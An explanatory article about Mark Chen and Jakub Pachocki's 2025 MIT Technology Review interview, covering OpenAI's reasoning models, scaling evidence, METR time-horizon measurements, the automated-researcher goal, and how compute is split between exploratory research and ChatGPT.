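# Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki's 2025 MIT Technology Review interview on OpenAI research

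## The interview and the two people interviewed

On 31 July 2025 MIT Technology Review published *The two people shaping the future of OpenAI's research*, a profile of Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki. They run research at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, Chen as chief research officer and Pachocki as chief scientist. The author, Will Douglas Heaven, is the magazine's senior editor for AI and, according to its biography of him, has a doctorate in computer science from Imperial College London. Press coverage of OpenAI tends to focus on its chief executive, Sam Altman. Heaven instead asked Chen and Pachocki where the research was heading, how it fits with selling products, and what had become of the company's work on controlling AI smarter than people.

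Heaven interviewed Chen and Pachocki while they were visiting London, in a coworking space that OpenAI uses near King's Cross. OpenAI's head of research communications sat in. The timing was delicate, as OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5, its most anticipated model in two years. There had been rumours that the model was late because it was disappointing, and it came out on 7 August, a week after the profile. Chen and Pachocki were still in high spirits, since OpenAI models had just done very well in a programming final and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

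### Two careers

Chen's parents worked at Bell Labs, and the family moved from the East Coast to California and then to Taiwan, where he went to high school. He studied mathematics and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and expected to become a mathematician. He told Rene Haas, chief executive of the chip designer Arm, on Arm's podcast that he began to program only towards the end of his degree, after a roommate goaded him into it (*Tech Unheard Episode 7*, June 2025).

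Chen then spent five or six years in finance as a quantitative trader, building mathematical models that decide what to buy and sell. A speaker's biography from MIT Technology Review lists Jane Street Capital among the firms where he worked as a trader, but Chen told Haas that he was an intern there in his last year of college. He said he later worked at a hedge fund and a high-frequency trading firm, where he was a partner. He says he learned from trading that nobody can fudge the benchmark, because a model either makes money or it doesn't. That may help explain why contests, with their fixed problems and strict scoring, appeal to him as a test of AI.

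Chen grew bored with finance because the same competitors chased the same goal a little faster each year. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, which Chen found both inspiring and frightening. He taught himself by training neural networks to play Atari games and joined OpenAI in 2018, when it was still a nonprofit. He says he arrived somewhat sceptical about artificial general intelligence and that the models' progress changed his mind.

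Chen's early research at OpenAI was on images. He told Haas he is still proud of Image GPT, which treated a picture as a sequence of pixels, much like the words in a text, so that the same kind of network that continues a sentence could continue a picture. Other groups at the time used separate architectures for words and images. Putting both into one model led to DALL·E, which generates pictures from written descriptions. Chen led the team that made DALL·E, the development of Codex, a model that writes computer code, and the team that gave GPT-4 the ability to interpret images. Outside OpenAI, he has coached the American team for the computing olympiad, so he also knows contest problems from the setter's perspective.

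OpenAI announced Chen's present job on 24 March 2025, although NBC Connecticut noted that his LinkedIn profile dated it to January. In OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), Altman asked him to push the frontier "in capability and safety" and to integrate research tightly with product development, two assignments that can conflict. Much of the job is choosing which projects to support. Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a podcast interview with Chen from the end of that year, described a laboratory of 500 people with about 300 projects to rank, and Chen as one of the people who decide which ideas get computing power.

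Pachocki came from academia, with a doctorate in theoretical computer science from Carnegie Mellon University, and has led research at OpenAI since 2017. As director of research, he was in charge of OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the team video game Dota 2, and later of GPT-4. OpenAI (2024) made him chief scientist on 14 May 2024, when it also announced the departure of his predecessor, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded the company and its team for controlling superhuman AI. The company credited Pachocki with turning its vision towards scaling, which means improving models by making them and their training bigger.

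He is also one of the main people behind the models that the interview is mostly about. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay on OpenAI's website, Pachocki (2026) dates the decisive results to mid-2023 and attributes them to a project called RLSlow. He and a colleague spent that night at the office. He recalls that they thought less about products or scores than about the sobering prospect of machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" within their lifetime. He wrote this three years later, in an essay that calls for stronger safeguards, but it suggests that he thought about capability and danger together from the start.

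Pachocki told Heaven that Chen shapes and manages the research teams, while he himself sets the research roadmap and the long-term technical vision. Chen added that the roles are fluid, since both are researchers and step in where they see something to fix. The division still helps in reading the interview, because Chen is describing his daily work when he discusses how OpenAI allocates people and machines across its projects, while it is Pachocki's job to have an answer about what the research should lead to in several years. Both men were still in their posts in September 2026.

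### The terms they use

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of text during pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Pachocki described the result to the journal *Nature* earlier in 2025, in an interview that Heaven cites. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models...*, he spoke of a "world model", a kind of internal map of reality with no timeline and no conscious structure.

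Researchers use perplexity to measure how well a model predicts text. To compute it, they take the probability the model gave to each word (in practice, each word fragment) that actually came next, average the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and raise *e* to that average. A perplexity of ten means the model predicts as well as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words each time, so lower is better. Scaling laws describe how such measures improve as computing power and data increase. In the simplest form, the prediction error *L* falls as a power of the computing power *C*, roughly *L* = *aC*<sup>−*b*</sup>, with *a* and *b* fitted to experiments. Each tenfold increase in computing power then cuts the error by about the same percentage.

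These laws let a company plan a very expensive training run with some confidence. Chen explained to Haas that researchers can predict the perplexity of a model of a given size, but not its abilities. Nobody could have used the laws to predict that GPT-2 would write coherent paragraphs, that GPT-3 would pick up a task from examples in the prompt, or that GPT-4 would pass college-level exams. Chen also thought that better algorithms had contributed slightly more to progress than extra compute had, but this is only an informed impression, since he was recalling a study he didn't name.

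Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model makes attempts, a scoring procedure grades them, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The grades can come from people's preferences, which is how a raw text predictor becomes a usable assistant, or from checking whether an answer is right. According to The Decoder's account of the *Nature* interview, human feedback can handle messier problems but is harder to scale up, while classic reinforcement learning works best where answers are clearly right or wrong. Mathematics and programming are the obvious examples, which is one practical reason they are so prominent in OpenAI's research.

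A reasoning model is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in written steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Pachocki told *Nature* that he would call this a form of reasoning, though not necessarily the way people reason, and he stressed that such models build on what they learned in pretraining. How much reinforcement learning adds was disputed at the time. The Decoder cited a paper suggesting that it gives models no new abilities and only helps them make better use of what they already know. Chen told Haas that drug discovery and chip design will never have an internet's worth of text to learn from, and that reasoning offers a way to use compute to learn more from less data.

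An agent is a model that acts on a computer over many steps to complete a task, whereas a chatbot only replies. Agents need access to a user's information, which creates risk. Chen warned Haas that if a model is connected to a user's email, documents and workplace chat, a determined hacker might extract everything.

AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Definitions vary even within OpenAI's research leadership. Pachocki once thought of mastering Go as a distant milestone. The Decoder reports that by 2025, the closest thing to his old idea of AGI was a model that does research on its own and has real economic effects. He expected substantial progress on autonomous research by the end of the decade. When Haas asked what it means to be sceptical about AGI, Chen answered only in economic terms, saying that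 a sceptic doubts AI will fundamentally transform the economy within five years. A forecast about AGI from either man is hard to assess without knowing which definition he is using.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend and act on acceptable values. It is distinct from capability because a very capable system may still pursue the wrong goals, and this matters more as the system becomes more capable.

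### The answers, and how far to trust them

Chen and Pachocki told Heaven that work on mathematics and programming develops general reasoning, not just narrow skills, and that the summer's contest results were a sign that the approach works. Chen thinks a good measure of progress is how long a model can work productively on a hard problem before it reaches a dead end. The two men said that OpenAI's research is heading toward systems that do research themselves. They also said that the demands of research and products conflict, but that the company can manage the tension. In their view, alignment no longer needs a separate team like the one it used to have, because it has become part of the core business.

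The passage on automated research is mainly Pachocki's, so its details should not be attributed to Chen, though people often read the whole article as the pair's joint position. The central claim about alignment is Heaven's paraphrase of what both men said. A paraphrase by a careful reporter is decent evidence of the gist but not of the exact commitment, which matters for a claim like "part of the core business". Headlines have added to the confusion. Techmeme's *Profiles of OpenAI's heads of research Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki*, an entry on a site that collects technology news, described the pair as discussing "the path toward more capable reasoning models and superalignment". Someone who read only that entry might suppose that OpenAI still had a superalignment programme, but it had disbanded the team in 2024.

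A profile is useful as evidence because it puts named people on the record, partly in their own words, and a reporter with Heaven's training is hard to satisfy with slogans. Chen and Pachocki were also in the room together, so each could correct or qualify the other, as Chen did on the division of roles. However, Heaven chose which answers to print, and both men are executives who were talking about their own company in front of one of its communications staff. The profile is good evidence of what they were willing to say in public in July 2025, but it cannot show how OpenAI used its money, compute or staff. That requires accounts, staffing records and testimony from people who have left, which should count for more than an executive's description of priorities where they conflict.

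The statements also differ in how easily they can be checked. A forecast of what models will do can be compared with what they later did, and a claim about how the company organises its safety work can be compared with its published tests and its incidents. A statement of belief, such as that mathematics calls for creativity, can only be judged more or less plausible. Other interviews give limited help by separating settled views from passing remarks. Eight weeks after the profile, Pachocki, Chen and colleagues (2025) returned to the automated researcher in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching*, a conversation with two partners of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The idea was clearly not a passing remark, though repeating it doesn't make it any more likely to come true. In September 2026 Chen spoke to MIT Technology Review in London again, this time to defend OpenAI's safety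 record after a series of incidents, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Readers can compare the two London interviews to see how the company's account holds up under pressure.

MIT Technology Review later corrected the 2025 article, and quotations should follow the corrected text, since copies elsewhere may keep the earlier wording. James O'Donnell, a colleague of Heaven's, urged readers of the magazine's AI newsletter, *The Algorithm*, to read the profile, so his recommendation is not an independent review. He did pick out an important point, which is that OpenAI's heads of research reject an idea many people find comforting, that a machine may win at mathematics and coding and still be no good at anything that calls for imagination. Chen had already given Haas his reason in June. He said that the best contest problems are designed so that no known technique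 fits them, and that the models had solved some of these in ways that surprised him. He called it a "slightly controversial claim" that models are better at invention than people think, but acknowledged that they answer the tasks people set them and do not yet propose good ones of their own.

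## Reasoning models and automated research: contests, benchmarks and experiments

Chen told Heaven that reasoning isn't "done", because the models know a great deal but cannot yet chain that knowledge together well. He also rejected the view, common in 2025, that scaling laws were dead. He wants to increase autonomous time, meaning how long a model can work productively before it hits a dead end.

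Pachocki argued more broadly that mathematics and coding train a general creativity, and he considers automated research the most important consequence of AI. In outline, his argument is that a hard proof or program calls for ideas as well as accuracy, and that reinforcement learning can reward successful attempts because the results are checkable. The model would then apply what it learned, such as when to abandon an approach, to problems outside mathematics, and eventually to research itself. This transfer is the doubtful part, because a model that had only become good at contests would also do well in them.

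### Two contests in July 2025

The heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals took place in Tokyo on 16 July 2025, with OpenAI as a sponsor. Twelve of the world's best competitive programmers and an OpenAI model had ten hours for a single optimisation problem, which involved moving robots across a grid in as few operations as possible. Nobody can find the perfect answer in the time allowed, so contestants write programs that search for good answers, and better answers earn higher scores. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who had once worked on OpenAI's Dota 2 project, won with a score about 9.5% above that of the model, which came second.

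The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each and two sessions of four and a half hours. An unreleased OpenAI model worked to the same time limits without internet access or other tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five problems for 35 points out of 42, the cutoff for a gold medal. OpenAI arranged the grading itself, using three former medallists who had to agree on each score, and published the proofs, so mathematicians could check them. A Google DeepMind model earned the same score that summer, graded by the Olympiad's own coordinators.

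Chen described this performance as "top 20 to 50". In the official results, 26 of the 630 contestants scored above the model's 35, so it would have tied for 27th place. More than forty students had the same score, so the tie extends to roughly 70th place. Chen's range is fair but a little generous, and it compares the model with teenagers at one contest rather than with mathematicians.

Contests like these are good evidence in some respects, because the problems are new, so a model cannot simply recall the answers, and people attempt the same problems under the same time limit. But an organiser has chosen each problem, knows that somebody can make progress on it within hours, and has decided in advance what counts as success. Researchers have to work all of that out themselves. The AtCoder result also rests on one problem on one day, and neither contest limited how much computing power OpenAI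 could use.

### Did scaling continue?

Chen's claim about scaling was hard to check in 2025 because OpenAI kept the relevant measurements private. Pachocki published them on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He argues that most methods in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data, and that the way to track progress is therefore to measure how well models predict.

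METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed the numbers two days later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had held out of training. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the break and by about 14% a year after it.

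The data clearly support Chen's claim that pretraining could still improve models, but they also show that it was adding very little when he made it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same, though they are nearly three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. This gap is good support for Chen's other claim, that reasoning could still improve a great deal.

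The published graph doesn't show whether the scaling laws held, because it relates prediction error to release dates, while a scaling law relates it to compute. If compute grew by the same factor every year, the usual power law would predict slightly smaller improvements each year, so a sevenfold acceleration needs some other explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed its problems around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and compute at once. The steep line would then reflect a period of catching up, which could end. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but the explanation fits the dates well.

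The measurement has weaknesses too. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Broader capability indices also show no break like the one in perplexity. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively explains this by differences in how well models turn additional written output into better answers.

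Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning altogether. Kaplan is chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much improvement happens outside pretraining, using reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to closed models such as OpenAI's. If it does, pretraining and everything after it have contributed about equally, and Chen was right not to choose between them.

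### Ordinary work

There is less evidence that skills from mathematics and code carry over to more open-ended work. In November 2026 METR reported results on tasks that depend on judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This fits Chen's reservation that models do not yet propose good tasks. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even in programming, work that passes a test may not be good. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

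Models have still improved generally. The research group Epoch AI found that capabilities began improving faster on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allow only five submissions and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such settings. If so, skills carry over better to new work that resembles the training, which is a narrower claim than Pachocki's about general creativity.

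### Autonomous time and METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle, and readers easily confuse it with Chen's autonomous time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. Skilled people attempt each task, and their time becomes the measure of its difficulty. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve for the chance of success. In simplified form, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

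*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>),

where *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

By spring 2026, the best models were too capable for the test, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026), relaying reporting by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If a week is 40 hours, that is about 17 times GPT-5's figure, or slightly more than four doublings in little over a year. The multiple is only approximate because the two figures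 come from different sets of tasks.

METR's time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model ran. If an agent completes a 40-hour task in five hours, the time horizon reflects the 40 human hours, though the agent's autonomous time was only five. Such a gap is plausible, because METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. If another agent works for three days on an open problem and keeps finding useful partial results but never finishes, it has done 72 hours of productive work by Chen's measure, but METR would record a failure. Autonomous time suits research better, since research problems rarely come with a known human completion time. It is also much harder to measure, because somebody has to decide whether the progress was productive.

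Steady doublings of the time horizon do not mean steady gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons also look far shorter on a company's real work than extrapolations from METR's measurements suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such extrapolations with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight because they compare extrapolations with messy workplace data, but a gap that large is unlikely to be only noise.

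### From research intern to automated researcher

The interview described automated research as a direction but gave no schedule. By September 2025, Pachocki and colleagues were presenting an automated researcher that could generate new ideas as OpenAI's larger goal. On 28 October, Altman gave target dates of September 2026 for an automated research intern and March 2028 for a true automated researcher. He added that the company might completely fail to meet these goals.

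Pachocki gave more detail in a later interview with Heaven, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (20 March 2026). By then the goal had become the company's "North Star" for the next few years, drawing together its work on reasoning, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The intern would handle tasks that take a person a few days. By 2028 many agents would work together as "a whole research lab in a data center", and the plan made Chen's idea of autonomous time a product requirement, since the system would have to work coherently for as long as needed.

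On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices.

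According to the report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks from the previous six months that would take a human four to eight hours. That may be the closest published figure to Chen's yardstick, and it suggests that agents often needed help with work a person could do in a day. High-level planning remained a minimal share of what agents wrote. Both findings are consistent with the definition of an intern, which requires human direction. But OpenAI set the goal, chose the measurements and used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded, so the announcement is weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

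An agent-workday is also a measure of activity. Four agents running side by side for two hours add up to one agent-workday, even if the researcher throws away everything they produce. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its compute had grown as well. Speeding up most of the work also doesn't speed up the whole project by the same amount. In a hypothetical project, if choosing questions, judging results and waiting for compute take 30% of the time, and agents make the other 70% ten times faster, the project takes 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37 of the original time, so it goes 2.7 times faster overall. Even with infinitely fast agents, it would go only 3.3 times faster. OpenAI likewise warns that the pace of progress probably won't match its metrics.

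In a more detailed follow-up report in November, agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They did well at monitoring training runs, as the title suggests, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

The best outside evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research concerns Anthropic. METR had unusually close access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase. (RSI is recursive self-improvement,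 in which AI speeds up its own development.) Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. Even so, the estimate makes OpenAI's similar impression difficult to dismiss as company enthusiasm.

OpenAI says its staff still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The system it wants by March 2028 would have to make many of those decisions itself, whereas an intern can leave them to a supervisor.

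## Exploratory research and product work: how OpenAI divides its effort

OpenAI's products need a lot of computing power and skilled people, and so would an automated researcher. Heaven asked how research and products fit together, and Pachocki said that products are tangents on the way to AGI and that he "wouldn't say research iterates on product". When Heaven asked whether releasing experimental models is still part of the research, Chen said yes and Pachocki said "to some extent". Pachocki also described a "natural tension" in which the company's needs fall on Chen, who called it "a very delicate balance".

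In *OpenAI's Research Playbook*, a June 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast, Chen explained how releasing models helps research. He said the best-known tests no longer separate good models from better ones, so OpenAI learns a lot from watching where a released model fails and how long a task it can handle. Pachocki's view has support from the product side of the company. Simo, OpenAI's applications chief, writes in *Joining OpenAI at 10* that successful products "are not the endpoints" and that the company is comfortable building capabilities before it has uses for them. These are statements of purpose, though, and a company can sincerely hold them while spending its money differently.

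### Why research and products compete

OpenAI cannot use the same chip to serve ChatGPT users and run an experiment at the same time. It can use its research chips either to improve the next model with methods it already trusts or to do exploratory research, which tests ideas that have no product attached and may lead nowhere. OpenAI could therefore use most of its compute for research and still do very little exploration.

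OpenAI also has to divide staff time between exploratory research and product work. Before GPT-5, users had to pick between models that replied immediately and reasoning models that took longer. Pachocki and colleagues said in September 2025 that it took a lot of research to work out how much thinking each prompt needs. The team behind a coding version of GPT-5 worked on style, how "lazy" the model was, and how long programmers will wait for an answer. These are research problems, but they come from the product, and the people who solve them could have worked on more speculative research.

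Exploratory work is also easy to postpone. Someone tuning the current model can often show a gain quickly, whereas research means "always trying something that will most likely fail", as one of the two men said in the same conversation. They had seen software bugs spoil experiments for months without anyone noticing. Having a lot of compute may make a company even more cautious. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that leading companies may stick to proven methods because a failed experiment costs far more when the training run is many times larger. However, testing whether an idea still works at scale takes a lot of compute, so these companies can also test ideas that others cannot.

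### How Chen and Pachocki allocate compute

Chen told Core Memory in late 2025 that he and Pachocki go through a spreadsheet of the roughly 300 projects every one to two months, try to understand each one, and rank them. The ranking guides how they allocate compute, and the allocation shows staff what the priorities are. Chen said the hardest decision is telling people that OpenAI can't fund their project right now, and he admitted that researchers find creative ways to make backroom deals for chips.

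He gave two reasons to think exploration is safe in this process. First, OpenAI tries not to react to competitors, because a small update gives a lead of only weeks or months and finding the next major method matters much more. Second, more compute goes to exploration than to "training the actual artifact", meaning the finished model.

Chen's main example is reasoning. When OpenAI began to bet on it, pretraining and post-training were both working well. Chen told Latent Space that colleagues asked why they should do something else when they had a machine that worked. He credits Pachocki and Sutskever with the conviction to go ahead, and says it still took a lot of steering to get the whole company behind the idea. This is good evidence that OpenAI could protect an unpopular project in 2023, but it is a single success chosen in hindsight, and outsiders don't know how many similar ideas the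 company turned down.

Pachocki described a stricter approach to dividing compute in April 2026, in Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026). According to the rough transcript Chiang published in *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, OpenAI explicitly reserves a large part of its compute for the most scalable methods, which it considers most responsible for general intelligence. Pachocki conceded that this isn't always the most efficient use, since a little of that compute could speed up many other projects. He worried that OpenAI would otherwise divide everything among interesting projects and never do the most important ones. He also said that research had increasingly "decoupled" from short-term product strategy. For instance, coding tools had been a secondary product for OpenAI, while most of the research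 was already aimed at what would come after the chatbot.

But Pachocki also said in that interview that, although a research leader normally tries not to focus too much on a model's immediate quality, this quality was about to become a major factor in the pace of research because models would be doing much of the work. If so, improving the next model is itself a long-term investment, which complicates the separation. It also gives OpenAI a credible scientific reason to use almost any spare chip for the next model.

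By June 2026 OpenAI was focusing on fewer bets and directing compute more from the top, Chen told Latent Space, with perhaps three to five bets for each research organisation. One organisation handles pretraining, another reinforcement learning, and a third alignment and the later stages of training. The big bets get large blocks of compute, and managers also get flexible pools to use on whatever they believe in. Chen said that ideas nobody at the top was pushing have become core parts of the roadmap after a researcher brought hard evidence for them. Unfashionable ideas now seem to depend heavily on the flexible pools, because researchers need some compute to produce that evidence. OpenAI does not publish how large the pools are.

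### What the spending estimates show

The best outside estimate of how OpenAI divides its compute is Epoch AI's, for 2024. It starts from press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on compute for training and $1.8 billion on inference (mostly serving users). The reports also gave $1 billion for research compute, but this was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years and so counted $2 billion. That puts research and development at $5 billion of the $6.8 billion total, or about 74%. Counting only $1 billion for research compute lowers the share to about 69%.

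These figures are uncertain, partly because they come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. They also leave out what Microsoft presumably spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)* adds that it isn't entirely clear what OpenAI means by its separate categories of training and research compute. Still, the figures would have to be very wrong for the true share of research and development to be below half.

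Chen's claim about exploration and the finished model also holds up well for 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs of released models at about $500 million, roughly 10% of the $5 billion. The method for GPT-4.5 is simple:

cost = number of chips × hours × price per chip-hour.

Epoch's ranges are 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 an hour. Multiplying these gives a total between about $130 million and $1.2 billion, so even the high end is less than a quarter of the research and development total.

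However, this doesn't show that OpenAI is unusually devoted to exploration. Denain and Wu made the same comparison for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final training runs took about 23% of research and development compute at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. All companies that train large models seem to spend most of this money on other work, because each final run requires a lot of testing first.

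At OpenAI, the other $4.5 billion or so paid for scaling experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and other development work. Much of this may have been preparation for the next model. A small test run that checks whether a recipe is ready for GPT-4.5 counts as exploration if the word covers everything except the final run, but not if it means looking for new methods with no product attached. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how the $4.5 billion splits between preparing models and looking for new methods.

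The distinction matters for a stronger claim Chen made in February 2026, when he told the Financial Times that "long-term, foundational research" accounts for the majority of OpenAI's compute and investment. For this to have been true in 2024, such research would have needed more than $3.4 billion of compute, about three quarters of all compute spending outside the final runs. This is possible if "foundational" includes most experiments on language models, but hard to believe if it covers only work unconnected to the next release. Chen was speaking about 2026, and OpenAI publishes no breakdown for that year either.

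According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget and about seven times the 2024 figure. As a hypothetical example, if exploratory research fell from 20% of compute spending in 2024 to 10% in 2026, the amount spent on it would still rise from about $1.4 billion to $5 billion. Researchers could then be right that their work had lost priority, and an executive could also be right that the company was spending more on it than ever.

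### The push for ChatGPT

In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT. Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude was getting much better at writing code. In the Core Memory interview, released that same month, Chen had said that OpenAI was not trying to catch up with other labs on benchmarks. He was speaking about research and Altman about a product, so both statements can be true. But Chen also said in the interview that OpenAI had spent the past half year "supercharging" its pretraining and could now match Gemini 3, which sounds like an effort to catch up.

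The most detailed criticism appeared in The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a syndicated Financial Times report that drew on ten current and former employees. They said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits", and several people said those working on anything other than language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas properly. A former senior employee said that you "always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets".

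Chen rejected this account. Besides his claim about the majority of compute, he said OpenAI had hundreds of bottom-up projects on long-term questions "beyond any single product", and that releasing models strengthens the science by bringing faster feedback.

Much of what the anonymous employees described is what one would expect from the policy that Pachocki set out two months later, though people who lose a contest for resources are likely to think it unfair. If a company reserves a large part of its compute for the most scalable methods, and believes that those methods are language models trained with reinforcement learning, researchers with other ideas will get less. The teams behind DALL·E and the video generator Sora also felt neglected, although both make products, so OpenAI seems to have favored language models over everything else rather than products over research. Chen's "majority"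 is easy to accept if scaling language models counts as long-term research, as Pachocki believes, but doubtful if it is engineering on a method that already worked, as some of his staff saw it.

### Jerry Tworek and the other departures

Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, announced on 5 January 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI after nearly seven years. He had led the team working on reasoning models and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*, belonged to the core group behind o1 and o3. He told his team that he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". In his exit interview, Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger*, he said he had found it hard to keep doing risky, pioneering work as the company changed. His complaint deserves more weight than most because he had helped lead the project that Chen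 uses to show that OpenAI backs bold ideas.

According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026), Chen responded publicly that OpenAI was "very excited about our 2026 roadmap". This does not answer Tworek's point. But the dispute behind Tworek's departure was partly scientific. He wanted to work on continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new data without losing what it has already learned. People close to him told the Financial Times that the leadership refused his requests for more compute and staff, which ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. Others familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's particular approach and thought OpenAI's existing architecture was more promising.

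Pachocki addressed the general question in April, without naming Tworek. He agreed that continual learning is "really the thing", but said that OpenAI was already building it. He counts a model's ability to learn from its prompt as continual learning, and sees reinforcement learning as a way to improve it. However, learning from a prompt leaves the network unchanged, so the lesson is lost unless something carries it into the next task. Chen acknowledged a similar gap in June, when he said that people naturally apply lessons from one task to later ones and that many researchers are still working on this for models. But he doubted that continual learning is a separate breakthrough that the field has to make.

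A research director who thinks an approach is wrong should be free to refuse it, so the refusal alone doesn't prove that ChatGPT crowded out exploratory research. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, Tworek himself blames competition that forces companies to keep showing strength, organisation charts that determine what research is possible, and salaries so high that researchers won't risk their jobs on research that is unlikely to succeed. Those pressures probably exist at any leading AI company, not just OpenAI, and Chen could relieve only some of them.

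The Financial Times linked two other departures to the same change of strategy, but they are weaker evidence about exploratory research. The economist Tom Cunningham complained in a farewell message of a growing tension between rigorous analysis and promoting OpenAI, which is a complaint about independence. Andrea Vallone, who led research on model policy, moved to Anthropic. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Her departure, like those over safety in 2024, raises a different problem from whether speculative ideas get compute. Chen's reply to the newspaper was about research funding and addressed neither case.

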